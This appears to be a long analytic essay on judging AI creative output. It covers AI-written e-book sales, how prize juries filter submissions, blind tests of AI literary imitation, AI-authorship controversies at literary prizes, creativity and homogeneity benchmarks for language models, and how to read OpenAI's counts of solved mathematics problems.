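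The most successful AI books were not obviously mass-produced. The top-earning byline made $1.7 million from eight AI titles, before Amazon's commission, although the random sample may have missed others under the same name. By contrast, Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing* describes Bill Johns, who has put 445 books written by ChatGPT on sale, some of which have never sold a copy. Coral Hart's 200 AI-written romances reportedly sold about 50,000 copies, an average of 250 each.

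Chakrabarty and colleagues also looked for phrases that occur in at most five books indexed by Google and nowhere in a large snapshot of the web. These phrases made up 41.6 percent of the text in the 200 top-earning AI books and 37.2 percent in their human-written counterparts, compared with 19.1 percent in 200 novels that had won or been nominated for literary prizes. AI books with more of these phrases earned more. By this measure, selling well is quite different from writing originally, for both people and machines.

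### Stable readership and falling revenue

Reimers and Waldfogel find that the number and popularity of human-written books stayed about the same from 2022 to 2025, while Chakrabarty and colleagues find that human-written books earned less. Both can be right, because Reimers and Waldfogel cover all kinds of e-books, including textbooks and traditionally published novels, so a loss in self-published romance might not show up in their average. They also project ratings over six years, and a lower price or a slower start reduces a book's launch revenue without necessarily reducing the number of people who eventually rate it.

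The type of average also matters a lot. Suppose 99 books earn $100 each and one earns $100,000. If the top book's earnings halve, average revenue drops by 45 percent, from $1,099 to $599. But an average of logarithms, which Reimers and Waldfogel use for ratings, would fall by the equivalent of less than 1 percent. Falling revenue among the most successful human authors would therefore show up strongly in a study that uses average revenue but barely at all in one that averages logarithms.

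The model that gives readers a 7 percent gain also implies a loss for authors. Under the same approximation, human-written books from 2025 would have had (1 − a)^(−σ) times as many readers without AI competition, or about 6 percent more. A loss that small would be hard to see in monthly data. The figure would be nearer 10 percent if readers treated books as more interchangeable, as they may well do in genre fiction. A reader who switches from a human-written thriller to an AI one she likes slightly better gains a little, but the human author loses the whole sale.

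So far, authors who published before the flood of AI books are releasing more books than they used to. Reimers and Waldfogel report in the abstract of their later revision that these authors' output without AI has held steady. In an online market for images, by contrast, Goldberg and Lam (2025) found that AI crowded out human work even as the quality and variety of the images increased.

### What a bestseller milestone would have registered

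The top-selling book with substantial AI text in the genre-fiction sample sold 80,431 copies in a year, or about 1,550 a week. Whether it made a national bestseller list depends on how many copies it sold in its best week. If it did, a forecaster would have had no obvious way of knowing that a book with AI text had made the list, because none of the books in the sample disclosed whether they contained any. Amazon requires authors to report AI-generated text to the company but doesn't tell customers. In 2026 the publisher Hachette cancelled a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, only after an independent analysis found that AI had written much of it.

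If a forecaster had been able to identify every AI book, and none had reached the bestseller list by the end of 2025, the milestone would have stood at "not yet" in both 2022 and 2025. Yet between those years AI's share of new e-books rose from almost zero to more than half, and its share of readership rose from almost zero to about an eighth. A single AI bestseller in 2023 would have been just as misleading because it would have exaggerated AI's effect, since AI books then added less than half a percent to readers' surplus.

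A bestseller list includes the single most popular book, which these studies mostly miss. A random sample of 160 would include the best new book in an average category and month only about 3 percent of the time. Reimers and Waldfogel suggest that the unchanged top 200 points to a limit on what language models can do for "elite cultural production". Their data is too weak to be very confident of that, particularly because the newest books in it date from 2025 and the models have improved a great deal since.

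## Can anyone tell whether an AI has written the best novel of the year?

Calling a novel the best of the year requires comparing it with the other candidates, whereas counting sales is enough to identify a bestseller. The comparison takes a known field of novels, readers who have read enough of them to compare, and enough agreement that another panel would probably pick the same book. When only people wrote novels, prizes could more or less meet these conditions, because publishers rejected most manuscripts and jurors read a fair part of what remained. The abundance of AI-written novels makes it much harder to read enough of the field, and blind experiments suggest that ordinary readers hardly agree with one another.

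### A jury with 100,000 submissions

Suppose a jury can read 150 novels a year and receives 100,000, which is less than a third of the new e-books that reached Amazon in one month of late 2025. The jury would need 667 years to read them all. If one person read each novel, and each took eight hours, 400 people would have to read full-time for a year. So some filter has to remove 99,850 novels before the jury starts.

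To see how much depends on the filter, assume that quality follows a bell curve and that the filter gives every novel a score. The jury reads the 150 novels with the highest scores and never makes a mistake in choosing the best of them. The outcome then depends on how well the filter's scores correlate with quality:

| Filter's correlation with quality | Chance that the best novel reaches the jury | Winner's typical (median) place among all 100,000 |
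|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | 0.15% | about 460th |
| 0.3 | 4% | about 26th |
| 0.5 | 19% | 5th |
| 0.7 | 55% | 1st |
| 0.9 | 98% | 1st |

With a correlation of 0.5, the best novel of the year fails to reach the jury about four times in five. The winner is still excellent, typically the fifth best of 100,000. That is good enough for a prize, which only needs a worthy winner, but not for a claim that a novel is the year's best. Real juries also make mistakes, which further lowers the odds that the best novel wins.

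The filter can also determine whether a human or a machine wins. Suppose that machines wrote half of the 100,000 novels and that their novels are exactly as good as the human ones, but the filter (again with a correlation of 0.5) scores every machine novel one standard deviation lower. The best human novel then has a 23 percent chance of reaching the jury, and the best machine novel has a 3 percent chance. A filter with the opposite bias would reverse these chances. The jurors wouldn't notice either bias, because they never see the rejected books.

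Seventeen full-time readers could screen all 100,000 manuscripts in a year by spending twenty minutes on the opening pages of each. They could judge how well the sentences are written, but they would learn very little about whether the story is still coherent 300 pages later.

### Blind tests of short passages

Most of the good evidence on whether readers prefer AI prose has the same limitation. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. (Chakrabarty also led the study of self-published novels.) The writers imitated 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, in passages of up to 450 words. Three writers imitated each author, earning $75 a passage with no time limit. They worked from 20 excerpts by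 the author, a description of the author's style and a summary of what the passage should contain.

Three AI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions. In a second test, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 living authors, making a separate model for each author. They cut the books into short excerpts, had a model summarise each one, and trained GPT-4o to write the excerpt from its summary. They left out the original passage that the model would later have to imitate.

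Readers then saw a human and an AI passage on the same content, without knowing which was which, and picked the better one. The 28 writers served as expert judges but never judged their own work. Another 516 readers had college degrees but no special training. For style, the judges also saw the original author's passage. The shares of choices that went to the AI passage work out as follows:

| | Experts: quality | Experts: style | Lay readers: quality | Lay readers: style |
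|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | 27% | 29% | 57% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned models | 58% | 74% | 70% | 80% |

The paper's main results are odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. The experts' 58 percent becomes 1.87 because the calculation divides the AI passage's odds of winning (58 to 42) by the human passage's odds (42 to 58), which counts the same lead twice.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports judgments from 131 lay judges and what seem to be the same experts on the same passages, so its figures don't add much independent support. It scores each pair by majority vote. On quality, the experts preferred the human passage in 82.7 percent of pairs against prompted models and the AI passage in 62 percent against fine-tuned ones. A majority vote exaggerates a lead. If each of three experts separately chose the human passage 73 percent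 of the time, the majority would choose it about 82 percent of the time.

The result for fine-tuned models is still impressive. For 28 of the 30 authors, readers judging quality chose the AI passage more than half the time. Each model wrote only one passage, so the test didn't measure how good the best of a thousand would be. The models are also two years old, and current ones are probably better.

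Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, compared with the $25,000 that the writers in the study would earn for a manuscript that long. Nearly all of the $81 was for training, and generating the words cost only $3. For $25,000, a publisher could therefore train one model and generate about 8,300 novel-length drafts, which the jury would need 55 years to read. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that these costs leave out the human work of turning raw text into a publishable novel.

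### What 450 words leave out

A passage of 450 words is less than half a percent of a 100,000-word novel. Chakrabarty and Dhillon concede that it may not reflect plot, character development or structure. They argue that a short passage isolates the voice and style that a writer has to sustain over a whole book. That is true, but the experiment didn't test whether anyone could sustain them. Nobody had to plant a detail in chapter two that matters in chapter twenty, or make a character change believably over thirty years. Every writer and model also worked from summaries of what should happen, so the judges learned nothing about who could invent a story worth telling.

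The study also compared the AI with talented writers near the start of their careers, who were working in someone else's style. The judges never chose between a machine's writing and Margaret Atwood's own, because readers might have recognised her published text. Imitation probably suits a model trained on all of an author's books better than a person working from 20 excerpts.

Studies of whole stories are less favourable to AI. *StoryScope* (2026) compared human stories with stories by five AI models for 10,272 prompts, using 304 features of how each story is told. The AI stories resembled one another and differed from the human ones, and a classifier could still separate the two groups very well after editing had removed the differences in style. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) summarises earlier studies with similar findings. In one from 2024,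 AI stories passed three to ten times fewer creativity tests than stories by successful professionals. A machine could still write a great novel, since an unusual plot can be a bad one and an outstanding book may be untypical of its source. But fine-tuning for style might fix the sentences without changing the storytelling.

### Readers who disagree

The experiments also measured agreement, using a statistic called kappa:

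κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means readers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. For judgments of quality, the experts' kappa was 0.41 on the prompted passages and 0.67 on the fine-tuned ones. The lay readers' kappa was 0.08 on the prompted passages. If both options are equally popular, 0.67 means two experts agree on about five pairs in six, while 0.08 means two lay readers agree on 54 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance.

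Chakrabarty and Dhillon also found that lay readers rewarded writing that flowed and was easy to follow, while experts paid more attention to narrative voice and imagery. One lay judge complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for writing long sentences. A panel of lay readers would say, by a modest margin, that a prompted model writes better than a trained novelist, but a panel of experts would disagree, so anyone comparing the two has to decide whose opinion counts.

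A literary jury would presumably be closer to the experts. But the 0.67 comes from choosing between two passages with the same content, which is much easier than ranking a comic novel, a war novel and a family saga against 147 others. Two juries working separately probably wouldn't choose the same winner often.

### Prizes that AI-assisted stories have won

Japan's Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Literary Award, a prize for short stories, accepts work made with AI. Yu's list *Award-Winning AI Literature* reports that the 2026 award received 2,107 entries, of which the organisers counted 491 as partly AI-made. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI to some degree.

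If using AI made no difference to an entry's odds of winning, there would be only about a 4 percent chance that three or more of the four winners had used it. But how the winners used AI weakens the case that it helped. For the grand prize winner, *Genome Tower*, AI apparently only supplied the name of a fictional disease. Rino Takinouchi started from material written by ChatGPT, then repaired its logic and changed the ending. En Shijima said that working with AI felt more like "choosing" than "writing". Only Shijima's story sounds as if it was made by selecting from plentiful AI output, and even there it isn't clear how much of the text AI supplied.

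An earlier Hoshi winner gives a better idea of what extra attempts contributed. Kamome Ashizawa made 101 stories with AI in three weeks for the 2022 award. The winning story was mostly Ashizawa's own writing, while the other hundred were mostly machine-generated.

Rie Kudan won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's most prestigious literary prizes, in 2024 with a novel that contained some ChatGPT text. Kudan first guessed that this text made up about 5 percent of the book, and later said it was about one page out of 143, used for the replies of an AI character. Only an unreasonably loose definition would count this as an AI writing a prize-winning novel.

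### A novel removed from the Goncourt list

The Prix Goncourt, France's top literary prize, is awarded for "the best and most imaginative prose work of the year" (Murua, 2026, *Thélyson Orélien Withdrawn from Prix Goncourt 2026 First Selection Over AI Controversy*). On 2 September 2026, its academy announced a first selection of 16 novels, including *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was that or die"), the debut novel of the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien. The academy removed it on 25 September because of allegations that AI had written it, which Orélien denies.

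An anonymous account on X made the accusation, and an analysis with the AI detector Pangram then appeared to support it. Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C’était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026) reports that Pangram's developer had no doubt that the novel contained AI text but conceded that a statistical analysis leaves some uncertainty. The academy said that an AI had very probably written most of the novel. The news agency AFP wrote in Hürriyet Daily News' *Top French literary prize drops novel over AI allegations* that nobody had conclusively established this and that different detectors gave different results. But the academy's president, Philippe Claudel, maintained in RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026) that the detectors all agreed.

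Kalache (2026), in *Monde du livre*, attacks the software as "inquisitorial" and accuses literary institutions of sacrificing an author to protect their authority. She also argues that people confused the AI charge with documented plagiarism in Orélien's older texts and are too quick to suspect a Black writer of fraud.

On 14 October, Orélien's Canadian publisher, Boréal, said it had nothing to establish AI use with certainty (Le Nouvelliste, 2026, *L'éditeur québécois Boréal maintient son soutien à Thélyson Orélien*). On 21 October, it announced that new evidence indicated the use of AI in the writing process, and it dropped him. The evidence was traces of AI in the metadata of his working documents. Legouge (2026) notes in *Cette fois, il ne s’agit plus d’un score* that these traces don't show what the AI did. Orélien says he used AI for research (Bossa, 2026, *Thélyson Orélien admet avoir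 utilisé l'IA pour ses recherches*) and wrote the book himself.

The case can't count as either an AI success or a failure. The allegation remains unproven, and the academy had already judged the novel to be among the year's 16 best before removing it over doubts about who wrote it rather than its quality.

Detectors are unlikely to settle disputes over whether an AI wrote a novel. In the blind experiment, Pangram flagged 97 percent of the passages from prompted models but only 3 percent of those from fine-tuned ones, so an entrant could probably evade it by spending $81 on training. Pangram flagged none of the 150 human passages, but those were in English, and the result may not hold for Orélien's novel, which is in French.

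Dancey-Downs recounts in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines* that the Commonwealth Foundation investigated similar suspicions about a story by Jamir Nazir, was satisfied that he had not used AI, and gave him the overall Commonwealth Short Story Prize. She adds that accused authors will struggle to shake off the stigma, whether or not they used AI.

### Who is allowed to enter

A prize that bars AI can't certify that an AI has written the best novel. If no AI novel ever wins the Goncourt, that will be mostly because of the rules. A machine-written book could win such a prize only if its author concealed how it was made, and the organisers would probably withdraw the honour if they found out. Something similar happened at the Japanese web publisher AlphaPolis in 2025. Yu reports that a fantasy novel won the grand prize and the readers' prize, and that its author said AI had made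 most of it. AlphaPolis cancelled the print edition and the manga adaptation and changed its rules.

A prize that admits AI-written books also judges the person who chose and edited the text. The Prix Pascal (2026), a new French prize for books written with AI, asks for manuscripts of about 300,000 characters, roughly 50,000 words. Entrants must declare which model they used and supply their prompts or describe their AI agents. The listed requirements don't include the number of drafts they discarded, so an entrant who wrote one careful prompt and another who read 500 drafts and kept the best could hand in very similar submissions.

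The organisers don't regard this as a defect. In the manifesto of the Prix Pascal, they say that an AI's ability to write a text "proves nothing" and that the jury rewards the author's conception. They expect the work to help with an ecological, social or ethical problem, which is reasonable but a different standard from literary merit. Yet they also promise a yearly measurement that will eventually show how much of the result is due to the machine. It is hard to see how the prize could separate the machine's contribution from the author's without a record of what the author rejected.

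The jury's workload is another difficulty. The timetable puts both the deadline and the choice of ten finalists in late November. At 250 words a minute, one manuscript takes over three hours to read, so 100 manuscripts would take each of the five jurors more than 330 hours. Unless there are very few entries, the jury will have to use some quick filter to choose the finalists.

These rules matter for the bet between Marcus and Brundage, which requires little or no human involvement. A Prix Pascal winner might not meet that condition, and a Goncourt winner could not meet it openly. A contest could instead include an AI's entry without telling the judges, as a Chinese science fiction contest did in 2023. Its organiser invited Shen Yang to submit a story that AI had written over 66 rounds of prompting, which is quite a lot of human involvement. The story won a second prize, but 18 stories shared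 that prize and 90 of about 200 entries won something, so the result was far from "best of the year".

### Waiting for the verdict of time

Many readers would say that later generations, not juries, have always settled literary worth. Samuel Johnson argued in 1765 that a book proves its merit by how long people go on admiring it, and he mentioned a century as the usual term. *Moby-Dick* sold poorly in Herman Melville's lifetime, and critics only recognised it as a great novel decades after his death. On this view, a mistake by the first jury doesn't matter, because later readers will compare the books again once the year's fashions have faded.

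There is a good statistical argument for this. If the average correlation between two readers' judgments is r, the correlation between the average verdicts of two separate panels of n readers is

n·r / (1 + (n−1)·r)

If we take the lay readers' kappa of 0.08 as a rough value for r, the verdicts of two panels of five readers would correlate at only 0.30, but those of two panels of a hundred would correlate at 0.90. Readers who barely agree individually can therefore produce a stable verdict as a group, and a novel that stays in print for fifty years has far more than a hundred readers.

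But a stable verdict shows only what one kind of reader thinks. A hundred lay readers and a hundred experts could each reach a stable verdict on the prompted models, and the two groups could still disagree. Later readers also don't judge independently, because they mostly read what schools assign and publishers reprint. Knowing that a machine wrote a book may also affect what they think of it.

Later readers can also only reassess books that somebody has read. Critics could return to Melville's novel because he was already a known author and libraries had kept it. Of the 100,000 submissions, 99,850 never reached a juror, and later critics would have little reason to open them. Rereading could usefully correct the order of the other 150, but it would probably never find the better novel that the filter rejected. It is also far too slow for a forecast, since a century-long test of the novels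 of 2026 would end in 2126 and the bet ends in 2027.

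## Is an idea still original when everyone can have it?

Psychologists can score originality without judges by counting how many people gave the same answer. In the Alternative Uses Task, people list unusual uses for an everyday object. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* gives the example of a brick, for which building a house is a typical answer and using it as a paperweight is a more creative one. Testers collect answers from a norm sample and award points for answers that few people in it gave. Rules vary, but a common one awards one point for an answer that at most 5 percent of the sample gave and two points if at most 1 percent did.

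Suppose that 10 people in a norm sample of 1,000 suggest grinding the brick into red pigment. Because only 1 percent of the sample gave that answer, it earns two points for originality. An AI system then suggests pigment to a million users, who all write it down. If the tester still uses the old sample, each of them earns two points. But if the users live in a country of ten million people, the share who would give that answer has risen from 1 percent to about 11 percent. Under a new norm sample, the answer would earn no points, even for someone who thought of it alone.

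When people came up with their own answers, the score measured both how hard an idea is to think of and how few people have it. Pigment is still just as hard for an unaided person to think of, but it is no longer rare. A fixed pool of past contestants works well for a programming contest, because a solution is just as correct when a million others have it, but it works badly for originality, because the score is also supposed to measure how few people have the idea.

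### Language models in the top percentiles

Many comparisons of people and language models use the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten words that are as different from each other as possible. The scorer turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses the first seven valid words to calculate

score = 100 × the average of (1 − cos(a, b)) over all 21 pairs

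Here cos(a, b) is the cosine similarity of two words' embeddings, which is higher for words with related meanings. The formula doesn't include other people's answers, so a list gets the same score no matter how many people submit it.

In *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, Chen and Ding (2023) found that GPT-4 outscored 96 percent of people on this task while always choosing the most probable next word, a setting that gives practically the same list to everyone who sends the same prompt. In *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024) compared GPT-4 with 151 people on three tests, including both of these, and found it more original on all of them. Another early study put GPT-4 in the top 1 percent for originality on the Torrance tests, an older set of creativity exercises.

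*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026), the newest large comparison, found weaker results for the models. It compared models released between January 2023 and June 2025 with 100,000 people on the word task. Several models beat the average person, but none beat the average of the top half of people, which is about the 79th percentile if scores follow a bell curve. GPT-4's best average was higher than 72 percent of human scores. The same model has therefore placed in the top 1, 4 or 28 percent, depending on the test, the settings and the people in the sample. Models have improved a lot since June 2025, so the best people may no longer be ahead.

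The repetition in the models' lists matters more here than their rank. "Microscope" appeared in 70 percent of GPT-4's lists, and "ocean" in more than 90 percent of lists from the later GPT-4-turbo. The most common human choice, "car", appeared in 1.4 percent. At those rates, two GPT-4 lists would both include "microscope" about half the time, while two people's lists would both include "car" in about one in 5,000 pairs.

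A high score may not require creativity. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) drew nouns at random from a dictionary database and found that no family of models scored higher than the random lists. They then changed the task so that the words also had to relate to a cue, such as "unity". Smaller models generally did best, because the more advanced ones kept closer to the cue and varied less.

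### Better stories that resemble each other

The best-known experiment on this trade-off is by Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly chose which writers got no AI help, which could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and which could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated six stories each, without knowing about the AI.

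Novelty ratings were 5.4 percent higher for writers who could request one idea and 8.1 percent higher for those who could request five. Usefulness ratings, defined as suitability for the audience and for publication as a book, were 3.7 and 9.0 percent higher. Nearly all the benefit went to writers who had scored low on the word task beforehand. With five ideas available, their novelty ratings rose by 10.7 percent and they caught up with the high scorers, whose ratings hardly changed.

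Doshi and Hauser also compared each story's embedding with the average of the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Similarity rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 points with up to five. The unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases amount to 10.7 and 8.9 percent of that range. The effect is modest, and the study can't show whether a reader would notice it. A rater who saw six of the 293 stories could not easily judge what they had in common with the rest, so a story could get a high novelty rating even if many others shared its premise.

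Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by asking AI for an idea, but people who read many of the stories are worse off.

### The same answers from different models

Writers who use different models may still get similar ideas. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. Individually, the models scored as well as people or better, but their answers resembled each other more than people's answers did. This held even when the comparison included only one model from each of seven developers.

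For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79 percent of cases, one model's responses to a request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, but this is less surprising because both belonged to the Qwen family.

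These similarities look extreme mainly because they are compared with pairs of responses to unrelated requests, which score only 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a much fairer baseline, pairs of responses to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceed 0.8. In the original study, 61 percent of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to add variety. So the models do repeat themselves, but their responses exceed 0.8 about two to three times as often as the fairer baseline.

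Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. Of 750 responses from 15 newer models, 80.5 percent compared it to a river. Responses about time were among the least varied across the twelve topics they tried. But people have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and without human answers to the same request, nobody can tell whether the models' metaphors for time are less varied than people's.

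Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, supply a human baseline for other tasks. They count a human answer as covered if at least one model answer lies close enough to it in meaning. They then check how many of the same answers a second group of human responses covers, using equally many responses. The models' figures are averages over five open models at two temperatures, the higher of which makes their output more random:

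| Task | Models, temperature 0.3 | Models, temperature 1.0 | Second human group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 20.8% | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Unrelated words | 22.0% | 55.2% | 89.4% |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | 39.9% | 53.4% | 88.5% |

The models mostly missed unusual human answers. In the fan fiction, they more often missed passages with fragmentary prose or characters from outside the Harry Potter books. The largest of the five models had 32 billion parameters, so these results may not hold for the leading models, although the bigger models in the study had no consistent advantage.

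The trend over time is mixed. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared open models from 2024 to 2026 on 25 measures of content and style. Responses from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while responses from different models became less alike on 14 of the 21 that did. The distance between different models fell by 10 percent when measured with whole-response embeddings but rose by 9.6 percent when responses were compared sentence by sentence. The sentence-level result deserves more weight because that method correlated better with people's judgments of similar meaning (0.61 compared with 0.42).

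### Counting only new and useful answers

Embeddings measure how similar two outputs are, but a user wants to know how many different answers a model can offer. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) built *NoveltyBench* to count them. They treat two outputs as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names doesn't count as a different story.

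The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs by this rule and used 1,000 of them to train a classifier. The classifier compares each new output with a random member of each existing group. The output joins the first group it matches, or starts a new one if it matches none. The "distinct" score is the number of groups among k outputs. The classifier matched the human labels on 79 percent of the remaining 100 pairs according to the main text (71 percent according to the appendix), so the counts are approximate.

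A model could get a high distinct score by writing ten kinds of nonsense, so a second score adds quality:

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) · Σ p^(i−1) · new_i · u_i

The sum runs over the outputs in order. u_i is the quality of output i on a scale from 1 to 10. new_i is 1 if the output starts a new group and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The parameter p, set at 0.8, is the chance that a user asks for another output after reading one. Suppose a model writes ten outputs of quality 8. If all ten differ, the utility is 8. If the first three differ and the rest repeat them, the utility is 4.4. If all ten are equivalent, the utility is 1.8.

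Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models on 1,100 requests, with ten outputs each. Five of them show the pattern:

| Model | Distinct outputs out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Someone who picked the best of ten GPT-4o outputs was choosing from about three distinct ones. The smallest Llama model had the most distinct outputs, but many were poor, and its utility was lower than GPT-4o's. These models are all about two years old. The quality scores also come from another model, and Jiang and colleagues found that such models' scores match human ratings less closely when the answers are similarly good.

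*NoveltyBench* accounts for a model giving a million users the same idea much better than a norm sample does, because an answer that the model keeps repeating counts only once. But it measures how varied a batch of answers is, not how original they are, so a river metaphor gets full credit the first time it appears in a batch, even if every other model has produced it too.

### Restoring variety

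Raising the temperature is the simplest remedy. Yang and colleagues found that it more than doubled the models' coverage of alternative uses. The share of model answers that fell within the range of human ones dropped from 97.1 to 91.7 percent, which they take as a sign that some were less useful. This is weak evidence of a loss in quality, because only 90.0 percent of the second human group's answers fell within the range. The loss in quality is clearer at higher temperatures. Nakajima and colleagues found that, at 1.5, some models could not reliably produce a readable list of words.

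Mixing models has limited benefit. As Yang and colleagues added models to a pool, each one reached fewer new human answers than the one before, and the whole pool still covered less than a single group of people who gave fewer responses. Mixing can also lower quality if the extra variety comes from weak models, and the smallest Llama's scores suggest that it might.

Prompting can make a model's answers much more varied within one conversation. Zhang and colleagues found that rewording a request or telling the model to be original made little difference. But when they kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, all three models they tried roughly matched the variety of eight human writers. Two of the models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, also beat the writers on utility, so the added variety didn't obviously lower quality. The writers were the researchers themselves,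 who thought their answers probably understated human variety.

This remedy doesn't help when a million people each start a new conversation, because the model sees only its earlier answers in that conversation. A company could reword everyone's prompts automatically, as Schaeffer and colleagues suggest. When they asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the embeddings became much more varied, but the number of different ideas did not clearly increase. The most common idea's share of all responses fell from 39 percent to between 18 and 20 percent. They did not test whether quality suffered. At that rate, if a million users asked for a metaphor on the same topic, at least 180,000 would still get the same idea.

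## What does a count of solved research problems show when thousands can be attempted?

Originality is easier to recognise in a theorem than in a metaphor because mathematicians keep track of open problems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open mathematics problems. The company said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9.3 percent of them.

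A model that solves each problem with probability p will solve about N × p out of N problems. The same 372 could have come from a model that solves 40 percent of 930 problems, or 1 percent of 37,200. A count of solved problems is even easier to raise through volume than a best result. Extra attempts bring smaller and smaller gains when a laboratory publishes only its best one, while the count rises in direct proportion to the number of problems tried, at least until the supply of open problems runs out.

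### Papers, problems and solutions

The count also depends on whether it covers papers or problems, and whether it includes partial results. Häggström (2026), in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, described each of the 722 papers as solving a famous open problem, but there are about two papers per problem, and many report only partial results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. The remaining 10 percent must involve some other kind of progress.

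| What is counted | Number | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved or advanced | 372 | 9.3% |
| Problems fully solved | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Problems on a "top 500" list | 90 | 2.3% |
| Results at "Fields Medal level" | at least 3 | 0.08% |

The Fields Medal is the best-known prize in mathematics. AI systems drew up the "top 500", a ranking of open problems by importance.

Partial progress can matter more than a full solution to a minor problem, but a plain count doesn't reflect this. The most striking example, which counts as one item out of 372, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis says they are all on the centre line, at 1/2. Mathematicians had excluded only a thin, narrowing sliver at the edges. OpenAI's model proved that there are no zeros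 beyond 7/8, which by symmetry also rules out those below 1/8, so a quarter of the strip is now known to contain none. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who says nobody imagined proving this without also proving the full hypothesis.

The model's success rate on the "top 500" problems was 18 percent if OpenAI tried all of them, and higher if it tried fewer. Its success rate on the other problems was about 8 percent at most. This is slightly surprising, because one would expect the important problems to be harder. Perhaps OpenAI put more effort into them, or famous problems have more earlier work to build on. The AI ranking may also reflect fame more than difficulty.

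The papers are also not independent of each other. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech and colleagues count 14 more papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. These 17 are only 2.4 percent of the papers, but OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a single mistake. The release's solution to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can tell if any given equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other new results in the release.

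### The choice of problems

A laboratory can change its hit rate by giving the same model different problems. If OpenAI had added 4,000 problems that its model couldn't solve, the rate would have halved. Leech and colleagues note that the company reported a rate of 45 percent in an earlier announcement. The fall to 9.3 percent doesn't show that the model got worse, because the two lists of problems may have differed greatly in difficulty.

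A success rate can't be calculated without knowing how many attempts failed. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published about two months before the large release, presented "a selection of ten results" on long-standing problems. Willison (2026) reported that OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 each, and pointed out that it did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. According to a rumour passed on by theHigherGeometer (2026), OpenAI tried about 500 problems. If that is right, and the failures cost as much as the successes, OpenAI spent about $100,000 per result once the failures are included.

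The October release is better documented. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this costs $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, 4,000 attempts would cost $400,000 to $4 million, or roughly $1,700 to $17,000 per fully solved problem. Even $17,000 is far less than a mathematician's annual salary.

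*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI had chosen among 10,000 programs in the informatics olympiad, but for those problems it did not choose the best of thousands of proofs. The 9.3 percent is therefore probably close to a single-attempt success rate on this list, though an agent can try and abandon many ideas in three hours.

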